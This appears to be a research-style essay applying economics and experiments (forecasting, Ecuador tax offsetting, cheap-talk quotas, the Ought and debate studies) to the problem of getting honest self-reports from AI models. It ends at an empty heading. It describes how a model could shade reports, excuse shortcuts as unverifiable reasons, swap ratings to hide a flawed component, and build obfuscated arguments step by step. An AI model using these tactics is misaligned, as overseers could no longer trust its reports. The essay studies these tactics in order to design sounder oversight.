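*Decision-facilitating use of accounting information* (Sedatole, 2017) appears to present an earlier analysis of the same company. Forecast errors became smaller there too, but positive bias increased. Sedatole attributed the increase to "classification discretion": managers could choose how to classify a source of demand, which gave them more opportunity and more incentive to bias the forecast. In the presentation's example, a manager could rate an event at 30%, 60% or 90%.

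*The Folly of Forecasting*, an undated seminar abstract from ERIM, the management research institute at Erasmus University, matches this earlier account. It reports that more accurate forecasts went with lower inventory, but that a larger positive bias offset the reduction.

Errors can become smaller and more biased at the same time. Suppose a manager's forecasts for two products are off by +30 and −30. The average size of the errors is 30 and the signed bias is zero. If splitting the forecasts into parts changes the errors to +10 and +10, their average size falls to 10 but the signed bias rises to 10. An overseer who tracked only the size of the errors would call this a success and miss that the forecasts now lean in the direction the manager prefers.

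The published paper reports a fall in positive bias where the 2017 presentation reported a rise. Ordinary changes between versions could explain the reversal, such as more data, a different measure of bias, or separating the scarce products from the rest. Separating them would matter if scarce products made up much of the data and bias in them was growing. The published version deserves more weight because it went through journal review. But because the direction of the change in bias differs between versions, it is weaker evidence for a general rule than the fall in the size of the errors, which all the versions report.

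According to the seminar abstract, the accuracy of sales forecasts had no measurable connection with stock levels before the change, apparently because planners discounted the forecasts and relied on their own historical data. The connection appeared after the change. Exaggerating a forecast achieves little if planners ignore it, so a form that leads planners to trust the figures also raises the reward for exaggeration. The form may therefore have made shading both riskier and more rewarding, and the balance could differ by product.

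An overseer with a long record of forecasts can correct for each reporter's habits, which is less crude than ignoring the forecasts. Among firms that answered the survey by Bloom and colleagues at least eight times, stable differences between firms accounted for more than 30% of the forecast errors. An overseer could subtract such a stable bias, but a reporter who expects the correction can exaggerate more to offset it.

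### What planners could see

The reform divided the question into parts and let production planners read the answer to each part. Brüggen and colleagues attribute the smaller errors mainly to the division, since listing the sources of demand helps managers remember those they would otherwise neglect. They attribute the fall in bias to the planners' access to the answers. Planners can question a manager's claim that a shortage at a rival is 90% probable and later check whether the shortage occurred, whereas a manager who submits only a total of 1,300 can blame a shortfall on almost anything.

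Letting planners see possible sales separately could also reduce the motive to exaggerate. Under the old form, a manager could prepare the factory for a possible sale only by including it in the total. Under the new one, the manager can honestly report an 85% event, knowing planners will see it. This helps the manager less than including the event in the official forecast, but it may be enough when ingredients are plentiful. When they are scarce, planners are unlikely to reserve any for an event outside the official plan, so honest reporting does little to help the manager. This would explain the exception for scarce products without assuming that managers of other products feared being caught.

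The rule itself may cause some of the fall in bias, even if managers behave as before. In the table, expected sales are 1,155 units, but honest answers to the new form produce an official forecast of 1,100, because the rule leaves out events less than 90% likely. A manager who used to submit an honest 1,155 would now appear 55 units less optimistic. The rule by itself lowers official forecasts if most of the omitted events would raise sales, and raises them if most would reduce sales.

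The study also followed one company before and after one change. A new sales director, a run of good seasons or a change in bonuses could have shifted the forecasts at the same time. Comparing products helps somewhat, since an influence on the whole company should have affected scarce and plentiful products alike. But it doesn't rule out other explanations, because the two groups also differed in their ingredients and probably in their markets.

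Separating the two changes would take four versions of the form, assigned to products at random:

| | Planners see only the total | Planners see the reasoning or the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Manager forecasts the whole | The old form | A total with a written explanation |
| Manager forecasts the parts | Parts that only the manager sees | The new form |

If bias decreased only in the right-hand column, visibility would be the cause, and a company could get the same benefit by asking managers to explain their totals. If it decreased only in the bottom row, splitting would be the cause. The chemicals manufacturer moved from the top left to the bottom right, so its results can't separate the effects of visibility and splitting. Chen and colleagues varied whether people forecast in parts but did not separately vary who could see the parts.

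### Why the two studies might differ

In both studies, splitting the forecast helped less when people had more at stake. In the laboratory, splitting improved accuracy less and raised optimism more when people received performance pay. At the manufacturer, splitting had no benefit for the products whose forecasts sales managers had the strongest motive to exaggerate. The manufacturer's results conflict with the laboratory's for the remaining products, where bias fell even though sales managers still had some reason to exaggerate.

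Visible parts and the 90% rule are two possible reasons. A third is that sales managers deal repeatedly with the same planners. The researchers note in Strategic Finance that repeated dealings make people more averse to lying and reduce forecast errors even without financial incentives. They recommend that managers and planners review the split forecasts together at regular intervals. The stakes differed too, since the laboratory participants' pay gave them a reason to hope for a good result, whereas a sales manager can gain from the forecast itself. Visibility would probably restrain the sales manager more because, like a penalty, it deters only people who know they are exaggerating.

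Neither study isolated any of these differences or measured what the reporters privately believed. Penalties are the more direct remedy for deliberate exaggeration. Strategic Finance cites experiments by Scheel, Thonemann and Slikker (2018) in which penalising forecasts that were too high reduced intentional bias. Companies rarely use such penalties, probably because they worry that sales managers would spend their effort on forecasting instead of selling.

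An overseer of an AI model could run the four-version test far more easily than a company could, because fresh copies of the model can answer each version without remembering the others. The overseer could tell some copies that a reviewer will read each part and compare it with later results, and tell others that only the total will be kept. But sales managers worry about a planner's questions because they will deal with the planner again next season, whereas a copy that answers once and keeps no memory won't deal with the reviewer again. Showing its answers to a reviewer will therefore deter shading only if its training has taught it to avoid being caught, or if it expects the reviewer's findings to affect one of its goals.

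## Tax returns in Ecuador when only one line was checked

A company's income tax return is a report in parts. The company states its revenue and costs separately and pays tax on the difference, so it gains by understating revenue or overstating costs. Tax authorities can often check revenue against other people's records, such as customers' reported purchases, but many costs leave no such record. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority began using outside records to check revenue on a large scale. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that the firms that corrected their revenue raised their reported costs by almost as much, so the authority collected little extra tax.

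### The notices and the response

To deduct their costs from value-added tax (VAT), firms in Ecuador must list what they bought from each supplier. The tax authority estimated a firm's revenue from the purchases its customers had listed and from credit card, customs and bank records. These sources miss most cash sales to the public, so the estimate was generally a minimum. Even so, 24% of company returns reported less revenue than this minimum.

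The tax authority emailed firms almost 8,000 notices about their returns for 2008, 2009 and 2010, asking them to file amended returns. For 2008, it told firms only that their reported revenue was too low, but for the later years it also gave them its own revenue figure. The sales and purchases had already taken place, so firms could change only what they reported.

The study had no control group. Carrillo and colleagues compared each firm's return after the notice with its earlier return, which works only if firms would not have amended their returns without a notice. Amendments were very rare before the notices and rose sharply only among firms that received them. The same comparison for firms that received no notice showed no significant change in revenue, costs or tax.

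Most firms did not respond. Only 19% amended their returns for 2008, 11% for 2009 and 16% for 2010. Some emails never arrived, but firms also had little to fear, because the authority could prosecute them for not amending only if an official had delivered a written notice in person. The authority lost far more tax from firms that didn't respond than from the extra costs claimed by firms that amended. If every firm notified about 2009 and 2010 had raised its reported revenue to the authority's figure and changed nothing else, tax would have risen by $193 million. The firms that amended accounted for only about $23 million of that. The actual gain over all three years was about $2 million.

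Firms that knew the authority's figure and raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap, and more than a third of amending firms matched the figure exactly. Firms that did not know it raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar, and 6% of amending firms matched it. The authority did not assign the two kinds of notice at random, but so many exact matches would be hard to explain unless firms were copying the figure. Since the figure was a minimum, it also let firms work out how much of their revenue the authority could not see. An overseer who shows a model the evidence in a log may likewise get an admission of only what the log contains.

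For each dollar of added revenue, firms also added 96 cents of costs, so their reported profit rose by less than four cents for each dollar of the original gap. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2014) report in the working paper version of *Dodging the Taxman* that over 15% of firms raised their costs by an amount within $100 of their revenue increase, although the median gap was $50,000.

### Why correcting revenue changed costs

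The researchers explain this with a model in which a firm weighs the tax it saves against the risk of punishment. Let π be the firm's true profit, π̂ its reported profit, τ the tax rate, θ the penalty rate on evaded tax, and *p* the chance that the authority catches and punishes it. The firm chooses its report to maximise its expected utility:

(1 − *p*) × *u*(π − τπ̂) + *p* × *u*(π − τπ − θτ(π − π̂))

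The first term covers the case where the firm is not caught, and the second covers the case where it has to pay the evaded tax and a penalty. Revenue and costs enter these payoffs only through total profit, so they matter separately only if they affect *p*. The amount of offsetting therefore depends on what makes the authority suspicious.

If *p* depends only on reported profit, the firm offsets the whole correction by adding a dollar of reported costs for each dollar of added revenue, because it had already chosen the reported profit that suited it best.

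Officials in Ecuador said they also looked at profit as a share of revenue, since a profit of $100 is more plausible on revenue of $1,000 than on $1 million. This gives a firm a reason to understate revenue, and even to leave out real costs, so that it looks small and profitable for its size. Once the authority has outside records, *p* jumps for any firm that reports less revenue than the amount in those records, so a firm that amends raises its revenue to exactly that amount. Adding equal costs would restore its old profit, but that profit would be a smaller, more suspicious share of revenue. How much the firm offsets depends on how strongly officials react to the smaller share. An offset of 96 cents suggests that firms expected a weak reaction.

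Outside records of costs would not have stopped the offsetting, because they are incomplete, like the records of revenue. Incomplete records give only a minimum for the true amount. A tax authority can use a minimum to detect underreported revenue, but it would need a maximum to detect inflated costs.

In the penalty model from the first section, a stricter check on one answer leaves the others unchanged, so the model does not predict this movement between lines. Firms in Ecuador had a target for the total, and when the authority corrected one line, they adjusted the other to reach that target again.

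### One return from first filing to amendment

The researchers reproduce a sample notice that shows reported revenue of $190,500 and an official figure of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. The other figures in this table are invented. Firms had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the tax was 21.25% of profit.

| | Truth | First filing | If only revenue changed | Amended filing |
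|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $255,300 | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $195,300 | $180,500 | $180,500 | $242,708 |
| Profit | $60,000 | $10,000 | $74,800 | $12,592 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 23.5% | 5.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Tax | $12,750 | $2,125 | $15,895 | $2,676 |

In its first filing the firm hides $64,800 of revenue and, to look smaller, $14,800 of real costs. After the notice it reports all the revenue but adds 96 cents of costs for each dollar of added revenue, $62,208 in total. Its tax rises by $551, instead of the $13,770 it would have risen without the added costs. The firm still understates its profit by $47,408, down from $50,000, but now by inflating its costs. Its profit as a share of revenue has hardly changed, so the amended return looks about as plausible as the first.

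If the firm had corrected only its revenue, it would have paid $3,145 more than it owed, because $14,800 of the costs it added were real.

### How much of the added cost was real

Carrillo and colleagues could not tell real costs from false ones, because that would have required a full audit of each firm. Some of the added costs probably were real, since 26% of all company returns reported lower costs than outside records showed. Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues (2024) found in *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* that audited firms in Finland later reported more revenue and higher labour costs, which suggests that some had been understating the whole size of their business.

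The researchers conclude that at least some of the added costs in Ecuador were probably false, though they cannot fully rule out other explanations. They doubt that firms had made honest mistakes, since 38% of those that raised their revenue had originally reported none. If firms had forgotten some sales and the related costs, the more profitable firms should also have earned more on the added sales, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. The reports of zero revenue are stronger evidence against forgetfulness than against real costs, because a firm that deliberately hid its whole business would also have had real costs to add.

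The close match between added revenue and added costs is stronger evidence, because few businesses spend almost exactly what they earn. Firms also favoured costs that are hard to verify. The line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which made up 6.5% of costs on the amended portion of returns, compared with 3.8% on the first filings. Most of the added costs still went on other lines.

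Offsetting also happens in countries with stronger tax administration. When the United States began collecting records of card payments to small businesses, the most affected owners reported up to 24% more receipts. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues found in *Does Credit-card Information Reporting Improve Small-business Tax Compliance?* that these owners largely offset the increase by claiming higher expenses, which no outside party reported.

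### Notices that firms offset less

In 2016 Ecuador's tax authority challenged costs instead of revenue. It wrote to 1,589 companies that had deducted purchases from "ghost firms", fake businesses that issue false receipts. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) found that about a quarter of the notices led firms to reduce the costs they reported. These firms removed 98 cents of costs for each dollar challenged but raised other costs, such as labour, so total reported costs fell by 72 cents. They did not systematically lower their reported revenue, and they reported $20.6 million more tax.

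Some misreporting therefore moved to other costs, but there is no sign that any moved to revenue. The researchers think firms may have feared that the tax authority would compare lower revenue with their customers' records. Those records set a minimum for revenue, which limits how far a firm can understate it. So checking one part of a report can work well if the other parts are limited in the direction the reporter would want to move them.

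Paraguay's tax authority tried directly to prevent offsetting. Best, Grosset-Touba and colleagues (2025), in *Como Usar Reportes de Terceros para Aumentar la Recaudación Fiscal*, tested sending randomly chosen taxpayers notices about sales missing from their VAT returns. The notices told taxpayers to correct their sales and change nothing else. Auditors followed up each case and could block the tax ID of anyone who failed to respond properly, which would stop that taxpayer from obtaining new tax invoices.

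Within nine months, 65% of the taxpayers had amended their returns. On average, the purchases they added came to only about a sixth of the sales they added, and they paid more tax. The response rate was 15–20% just before the deadline, similar to Ecuador's, and kept rising for months afterwards, most likely because blocked tax IDs had begun to disrupt business.

The authority introduced the instruction and the follow-up together, so the trial cannot show which of them limited the offsetting. A purchase on a VAT return is also another firm's sale, which may make it easier to check than many costs on an income tax return. Each follow-up notice brought in about $127 and cost about $93 to handle, roughly 80% of which went to reviewing taxpayers' objections.

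### The cost line in a model's report on its own work

When a model reports on its own work, anything it subtracts that nobody else recorded is equivalent to an unverifiable cost line on a tax return. Suppose an overseer wants to know how many shortcuts a coding model took during a long task. The overseer asks the model how many times its work departed from the specification and how many of those departures had a good reason, such as an ambiguous instruction, then subtracts the second number from the first. The overseer can count the departures by comparing the code with the specification, but has no independent record of the reasons.

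| | First report | After the overseer finds 30 departures |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the specification | 12 | 30 |
| Departures with a good reason | 10 | 27 |
| Shortcuts | 2 | 3 |

The model has reported 18 more departures but only one more shortcut. Other lines could serve the same purpose, such as failures it attributes to a faulty tool or unfinished work it describes as outside the task. A log that captures only some tool failures has the same weakness as incomplete cost records. It confirms that at least some of the excuses are true but does not limit how many the model can make.

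Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments may do best to allow only deductions that are easy to verify. An overseer could similarly accept a reason only if the model quotes the ambiguous instruction or identifies the command that failed. This would count some honest departures as shortcuts, just as correcting only the revenue would have overtaxed the firm in the example. The overseer could also limit the answers as a whole, for instance by capping the share of departures that a model can excuse.

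In the 2014 version of their paper, Carrillo and colleagues also note that checking revenue leaves misreporting on fewer lines, so auditors can concentrate on those. Similarly, if software can count departures, human reviewers can spend their time on the reasons.

A model might not offset a correction as precisely as these firms did. A firm sees its whole return and can choose what costs to report to suit its new revenue. A fresh copy of a model that sees only the question about reasons doesn't know how many departures another copy has admitted, so it could still claim too many good reasons, but it couldn't match them to the correction. A model that merely tends to give flattering answers may also have no target for the total, so correcting one answer would not make it change another.

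An overseer could test for offsetting by correcting the number of departures in a random selection of reports and asking the model to revise them. Even an honest model would then add some reasons, so the overseer needs to know how many to expect. If reviewers examine a random sample and find good reasons for half the departures, an honest model should add about nine reasons when the correction adds 18 departures. The model in the table added 17.

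## What economic theory says about linking many answers

Firms in Ecuador could switch from hiding revenue to inflating costs because each line of their tax return gave them a separate chance to misreport. Economists have studied ways to link answers so that a favourable answer to one question leaves less room for a favourable answer to another. These links can restrain a reporter even when the overseer can't check any single answer.

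### One question and no check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a reporter who knows a number and an overseer who acts on the reporter's message. The reporter wants a somewhat different action from the one the overseer would choose, and faces no penalty for a false message. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the reporter in effect reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in.

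*Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives figures for the standard example. Suppose a coding model knows the quality of a component it wrote, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseer wants an accurate estimate, while the model wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the overseer's estimate and the estimate it wants. If the overseer believed the exact numbers the model reported, the model would add 0.1 to each. The overseer would learn to subtract 0.1, the model would add more, and the numbers would lose their meaning.

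An overseer can still trust two vague messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". An overseer who believes them estimates 0.15 after the first and 0.65 after the second. If the true quality is exactly 0.3, the model's preferred estimate is 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Below 0.3 the model does better with the lower estimate, and above 0.3 with the higher one, so it has no reason to send the wrong message. The messages reduce the overseer's typical error from 0.29 to 0.18. A smaller conflict of interest allows messages that distinguish more ranges, but if the model's preferred estimate is more than 0.25 above the true quality, its messages convey no information.

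Unlike the overseer in the first section's penalty model, this one knows the coding model's motive and allows for it, so its estimates are right on average. But it gets less information because of the conflict of interest.

### A fixed number of favourable answers

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) starts with two people who must choose between two options. Each prefers one option, either weakly or strongly, and only that person knows how strongly. If strong preferences count for more, both people will claim to have one. But if they face two such decisions and each may claim a strong preference only once, each person's claim indicates which decision they care about more, and they have no reason to lie about that.

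The general method is a quota that requires each person to give each possible answer as often as everyone expected in advance. The group then acts as if the answers were true. As the number of linked decisions grows, the average loss from private information shrinks towards zero.

This result assumes that the decisions are similar and independent, that each person's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each decision, and that everyone knows how often each strength of preference occurs. It also assumes that the rule for turning answers into decisions is efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. Efficiency removes the gain from swapping two answers, because if a person could gain by swapping them without affecting anyone else, the rule would not be efficient.

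Jackson and Sonnenschein also assume that each person's information matters only to that person, but an overseer usually asks about facts that matter to the overseer too. A nearly truthful equilibrium still exists in that case, but some settings also have equilibria in which the answers are far from true.

Quotas force some false answers even from an honest reporter. Suppose each of ten components has a 50% chance of being sound, and the model must rate exactly five high. Exactly five will be sound only about a quarter of the time, and on average the model must misrate 1.2 of the ten, or 12%. With 100 components the average is 4%, and with 1,000 it is 1.3%. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) had to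 loosen the original paper's limit on lies, but the share still approaches zero as the number of questions grows.

An overseer may not need to know what the reporter wants, although the mayor in Boutilier's example did. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), the overseer is unsure of both the reporter's preferences and the information it can provide. Under the best rule, the overseer fixes in advance how often it will take each action, whatever the reporter reveals, and then uses the information as well as it can while keeping to those frequencies.

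### Ranking things the reporter would exaggerate

A professor who wants every student to get a job may praise them all, so an employer learns little from the praise. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the employer can still believe the professor's ranking, because moving one student up moves another down.

They prove this for a reporter whose total benefit is the sum of its benefits from each item. The items must look alike to the overseer in advance, and the reporter must have the same stake in each. A higher rating must also benefit the reporter at least as much for a better item as for a worse one. Ranking the items truthfully is then an equilibrium, no matter how much the reporter would exaggerate about each item on its own. If the items are also independent, ranking very many of them reveals almost everything about how good each one is, just as a student's rank in a huge class indicates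 a lot about their ability.

The reporter may prefer a less detailed ranking. In one of their examples, a professor who wants students to get jobs ranks them for an employer, who hires anyone whose expected quality is above 0.6. Each student's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With no information, every student has an expected quality of 0.5 and nobody is hired. A full ranking of three students gives them expected qualities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so one is hired. But if the professor names the top two without saying which is better, each has an expected quality of 0.625 and both are hired. By the same arithmetic, fully ranking ten students gets four hired, while naming the top seven as a group gets all seven hired. An overseer who wants detail should therefore set the size of the groups instead of leaving it to the reporter.

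### Ten components, five high ratings

Suppose a model has written ten components, five sound and five fragile, and the overseer has time to review five. The model gains 1 for each component it rates high, because high ratings make a review less likely. In the last column of the table, the model gains 3 instead of 1 for rating component 7 high. Component 7 is fragile and contains a shortcut that the model benefits from hiding.

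| Ratings | Number rated high | Gain with equal stakes | Gain with a special stake in component 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota, everything rated high | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Quota of five, rated truthfully | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quota of five, component 7 swapped with a sound one | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The quota prevents the model from inflating the number of high ratings. If the stakes are equal across components, the model also gains nothing by swapping two of them, but it has no incentive to rate them truthfully either and could pick five at random to save effort. Even a weak check would then be enough to make truthful rating the better choice. The model would have a reason to be truthful without a check if a high rating were worth more to it on a sound component than on a fragile one, for instance because a fragile component that escaped review might later fail and be traced back to the model.

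With a special stake, the model gains 2 by swapping component 7's rating with a sound component's, and the number of high ratings doesn't reveal the swap. The quota even helps hide the shortcut. Without the quota, the overseer would ignore ten identical ratings and review five components at random, with a 50% chance of including component 7. With it, an overseer who trusts the ratings reviews the five components rated low and never looks at component 7. The overseer could reduce this risk by also reviewing some components rated high.

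An overseer who knows that the stakes are unequal can discount the ranking to account for them. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, the reporter wants each estimate to be 0.5 too high, twice the level at which a single question becomes useless. Comparing two items still conveys information if the reporter cares less than three times as much about one as about the other. If the reporter wants each estimate to be 1 too high, that limit falls to five thirds. Adding items helps because some of them will have similar stakes. In this second case, if no stake is more than ten times another, six independent items guarantee some informative comparison. But these results assume that the overseer knows the stakes, and the overseer may not know a model's reason for protecting one component.

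### Order without level

Quotas and rankings show which components are better, but not how good they are overall. The model must rate five of the ten components high whether two or eight are sound, so the overseer cannot learn how many are sound from the number of high ratings.

More questions don't help if the expected frequency is wrong. Suppose the overseer expects half of 1,000 components to be sound, but only 200 are. The quota forces the model to rate 300 fragile components high. That is 30% of the total, and the share would be the same with a million components.

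A shared cause creates the same difficulty. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of an analyst who ranks stocks whose values depend partly on the market and partly on the individual company. A long ranking reveals the part specific to each company but never the state of the market. Similarly, if a model misread the specification and this made every component worse, a ranking of the components would not reveal the error.

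A quota therefore can't answer the first section's question about how many of 1,000 programming tasks would involve a shortcut, because the overseer would need to know the answer, 200, to set the right quota. If the overseer asked the model for the expected frequency, the model could shade that figure too. Engelmann and Grimm (2008), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, point out that parties negotiating a coalition have a similar reason to claim they care strongly about almost everything, since this could win them a larger quota.

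The overseer could instead estimate the frequency by auditing a random sample, then use a quota to locate the problems. Adding components of known quality to a ranking would not reliably show the overall level of quality, because the model gains and loses nothing from how those components rank and could place all its own work above them.

### Quotas and recommendations in the laboratory

Engelmann and Grimm tested Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota with pairs of people who always disagreed about which version of a project to choose. In each of 40 rounds, a computer gave each person a strong or weak preference with equal probability, worth 60 or 30 pence if that person's version won. The person who stated the stronger preference won, and a coin flip settled ties.

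When partners changed at random and there was no quota, people overwhelmingly exaggerated how strong their preferences were. Two honest players would earn about 17% more on average than two who always exaggerated, but someone facing an honest partner could earn 29% more by exaggerating than by being honest. Another 24 people could claim a strong preference in at most 20 of the 40 rounds. With this quota, they achieved nearly all of the possible gain in efficiency. When people dealt with each other repeatedly without a quota, honesty and efficiency improved significantly only if they could choose their partners.

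The experiment met the theory's main assumptions, since strong preferences came up half the time on average and everyone knew it. It shows that people can use a correct quota well, but doesn't test what happens when the quota is wrong.

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested comparisons instead. In each round, a consultant knew which of two projects was better and recommended one to a client. The client could also take an outside option that paid the consultant nothing. The table shows how often the 40 consultants recommended the worse project in the last five rounds of each version.

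| Consultant's pay and what the client knew | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better |
|---|---|---|
| $8 for either project | 11% | 10% |
| $10 for A and $5 for B, known to the client | 41% | 13% |
| $10 for A and $5 for B, client unsure of this | 56% | 19% |
| $8 for either project, client unsure of this | 13% | 51% |
| $8 for either project, but A could be worth twice as much to the client as B | 62% | 3% |

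When consultants earned the same for either project, clients accepted 79% of their recommendations. In theory, without advice, clients would have chosen one of the two projects only half the time. When consultants earned twice as much for project A, clients accepted only 45% of recommendations for it, although they would have earned more by accepting 68%.

Clients who weren't sure how the consultant was paid were suspicious of recommendations for A. This gave consultants who were paid the same for either recommendation a reason to recommend B even when A was better, and they did so about half the time. Similarly, if an overseer suspects a model of favouring its own code, a model without that bias might mark its own code down to seem credible.

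In theory, a consultant who doesn't mind lying would always recommend A when it pays double. Only 41% of the relevant recommendations were false, which suggests that many people were reluctant to lie. Across all the situations where theory predicted that lying would pay, 8 of the 40 consultants lied less than 20% of the time and 7 lied at least 80% of the time. A model's training might make it more or less reluctant than these students, so these rates may not apply to models.

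### When rewards for accuracy cause misreporting

An overseer's own rewards can also give a reporter a reason to mislead. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) studies people who make a choice and then state a belief about it. Suppose someone answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that the answer is right. A right answer earns $1, and the stated probability earns $10 minus ten times its Brier charge. A person who gives two answers a 50% chance each, and a third no chance, expects to earn $8 by being honest. The same person can earn $10 by choosing the third answer and stating a probability of 0%. The scoring rule rewards an honest belief about whichever answer the person gives, but it also makes it profitable to give an answer the person knows is wrong.

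A different payment rule removes the problem. After the person states a probability, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is lower than the stated probability, the person wins a prize when the answer is right. Otherwise, the person wins the prize with a probability equal to the number. Stating the true probability is still the best strategy, but now choosing an answer that is more likely to be right also raises the chance of winning. The torn person wins 62.5% of the time by answering honestly and 50% by choosing the answer that is certainly wrong.

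Pęski and Stewart show that an overseer can always elicit the payoff a person expects from a choice, or the expected loss compared with the best choice in hindsight, without distorting the choice. The overseer often can't do the same for the probability that the choice was the best one. On a test with several questions and a reward for each right answer, an overseer can elicit how much a person expects to improve from one part to the next without distorting their answers, but not how likely they think their total score is to exceed a cutoff. Someone who expects to finish near the cutoff might fail some questions on purpose to be sure of finishing below it.

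An overseer who rewards a model both for completing tasks and for predicting its results should therefore ask how many tasks it expects to complete, not how likely it is to complete at least 90% of them. But these results assume that the reporter cares only about the rewards the overseer controls. A model that also wants to appear capable could still shade its prediction.

Forecasting contests create a different problem by giving a single prize to whoever has the best total score. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove that honest forecasting is not always the best strategy even when a contest includes many events, contrary to what many people believe. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing. The informed forecaster gains by moving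 its forecasts towards those of its rivals, however many events there are.

Suppose the best forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of happening, while every rival says 50%. Saying 90% beats the rivals on the Brier score only if more than 70% of the events happen, while saying 70% beats them if more than 60% happen. The less confident forecast has a worse expected score, but with 20 events it cuts the chance of failing to win outright from about 1.1% to 0.04%.

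As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win anyway, so the gain from hedging becomes tiny, but the distortion in the forecasts doesn't shrink. A small separate payment for accuracy on each event could outweigh that gain. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be approximately truthful if both have a realistic chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes. An overseer who deploys only the best-scoring of several models would be running this kind of contest, and could expect the most distortion when one model is far ahead.

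## Arguments split into steps by someone defending a false answer

With a quota or a ranking, the overseer decides what to ask. But a model that has to justify an answer usually chooses the steps of its argument, and it can choose steps that are hard to fault. An overseer who checks those steps one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the answer is false.

### Judging one step without seeing the rest

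In 2020 the research organisation Ought tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

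The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims and judged how likely the main claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and judged how well the quotations supported it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. Judges who saw evidence did somewhat better.

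| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of an argument with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These gains are modest, since rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. Ought also chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results, and other cut-offs did worse. With one of these, a step passed if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false. The method then accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, out of 49 claims in total. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that subclaims helped.

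For eight of the nine false claims, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One expert had to defend the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because rebuttals could contain only quotations and nothing in the review stated that a link was missing.

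Choosing the excerpts also gave the first expert an advantage. To support a claim that a film was about high-school activists, one such expert quoted the reviewer calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were too scattered across the review to fit into a short quotation.

Ought did not compare these arguments with ones the judges had split themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors came from letting the defender choose the steps.

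### A flaw that neither side can find

Ought's second expert had read the review and could at least see what was wrong with a false claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which an opponent knows the answer is false but can't find the faulty step.

They were testing debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters defend different answers and break their arguments into claims. They then choose one disputed claim, break it into smaller claims, and repeat this until they reach a claim that a judge can settle without reading the rest of the argument. For the method to work, the honest debater must be able to steer the dispute towards the flaw in the other debater's argument.

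In the tests, people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew too little physics to solve them. Dishonest debaters could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. The recipe is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may be false.
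2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, and keep going.

When a debater supports a false answer with a subclaim, either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply the answer, and neither debater knows which. In Barnes and Christiano's formal logic version, exactly one of the final claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Two rounds produce four claims and seven produce 128, so after seven rounds each claim is more than 99% likely to be true.

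Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. A quick mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater who wants to show that the number has no smaller prime factors can pick some number X and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
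- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, other than possibly itself.

At least one of these claims must be false. But if X is chosen so that both look equally likely, the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could reliably tell which claim is false for any X could find a factor in about a thousand steps by moving X up or down.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments contained no such obvious clue.

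### Why each step can look sound

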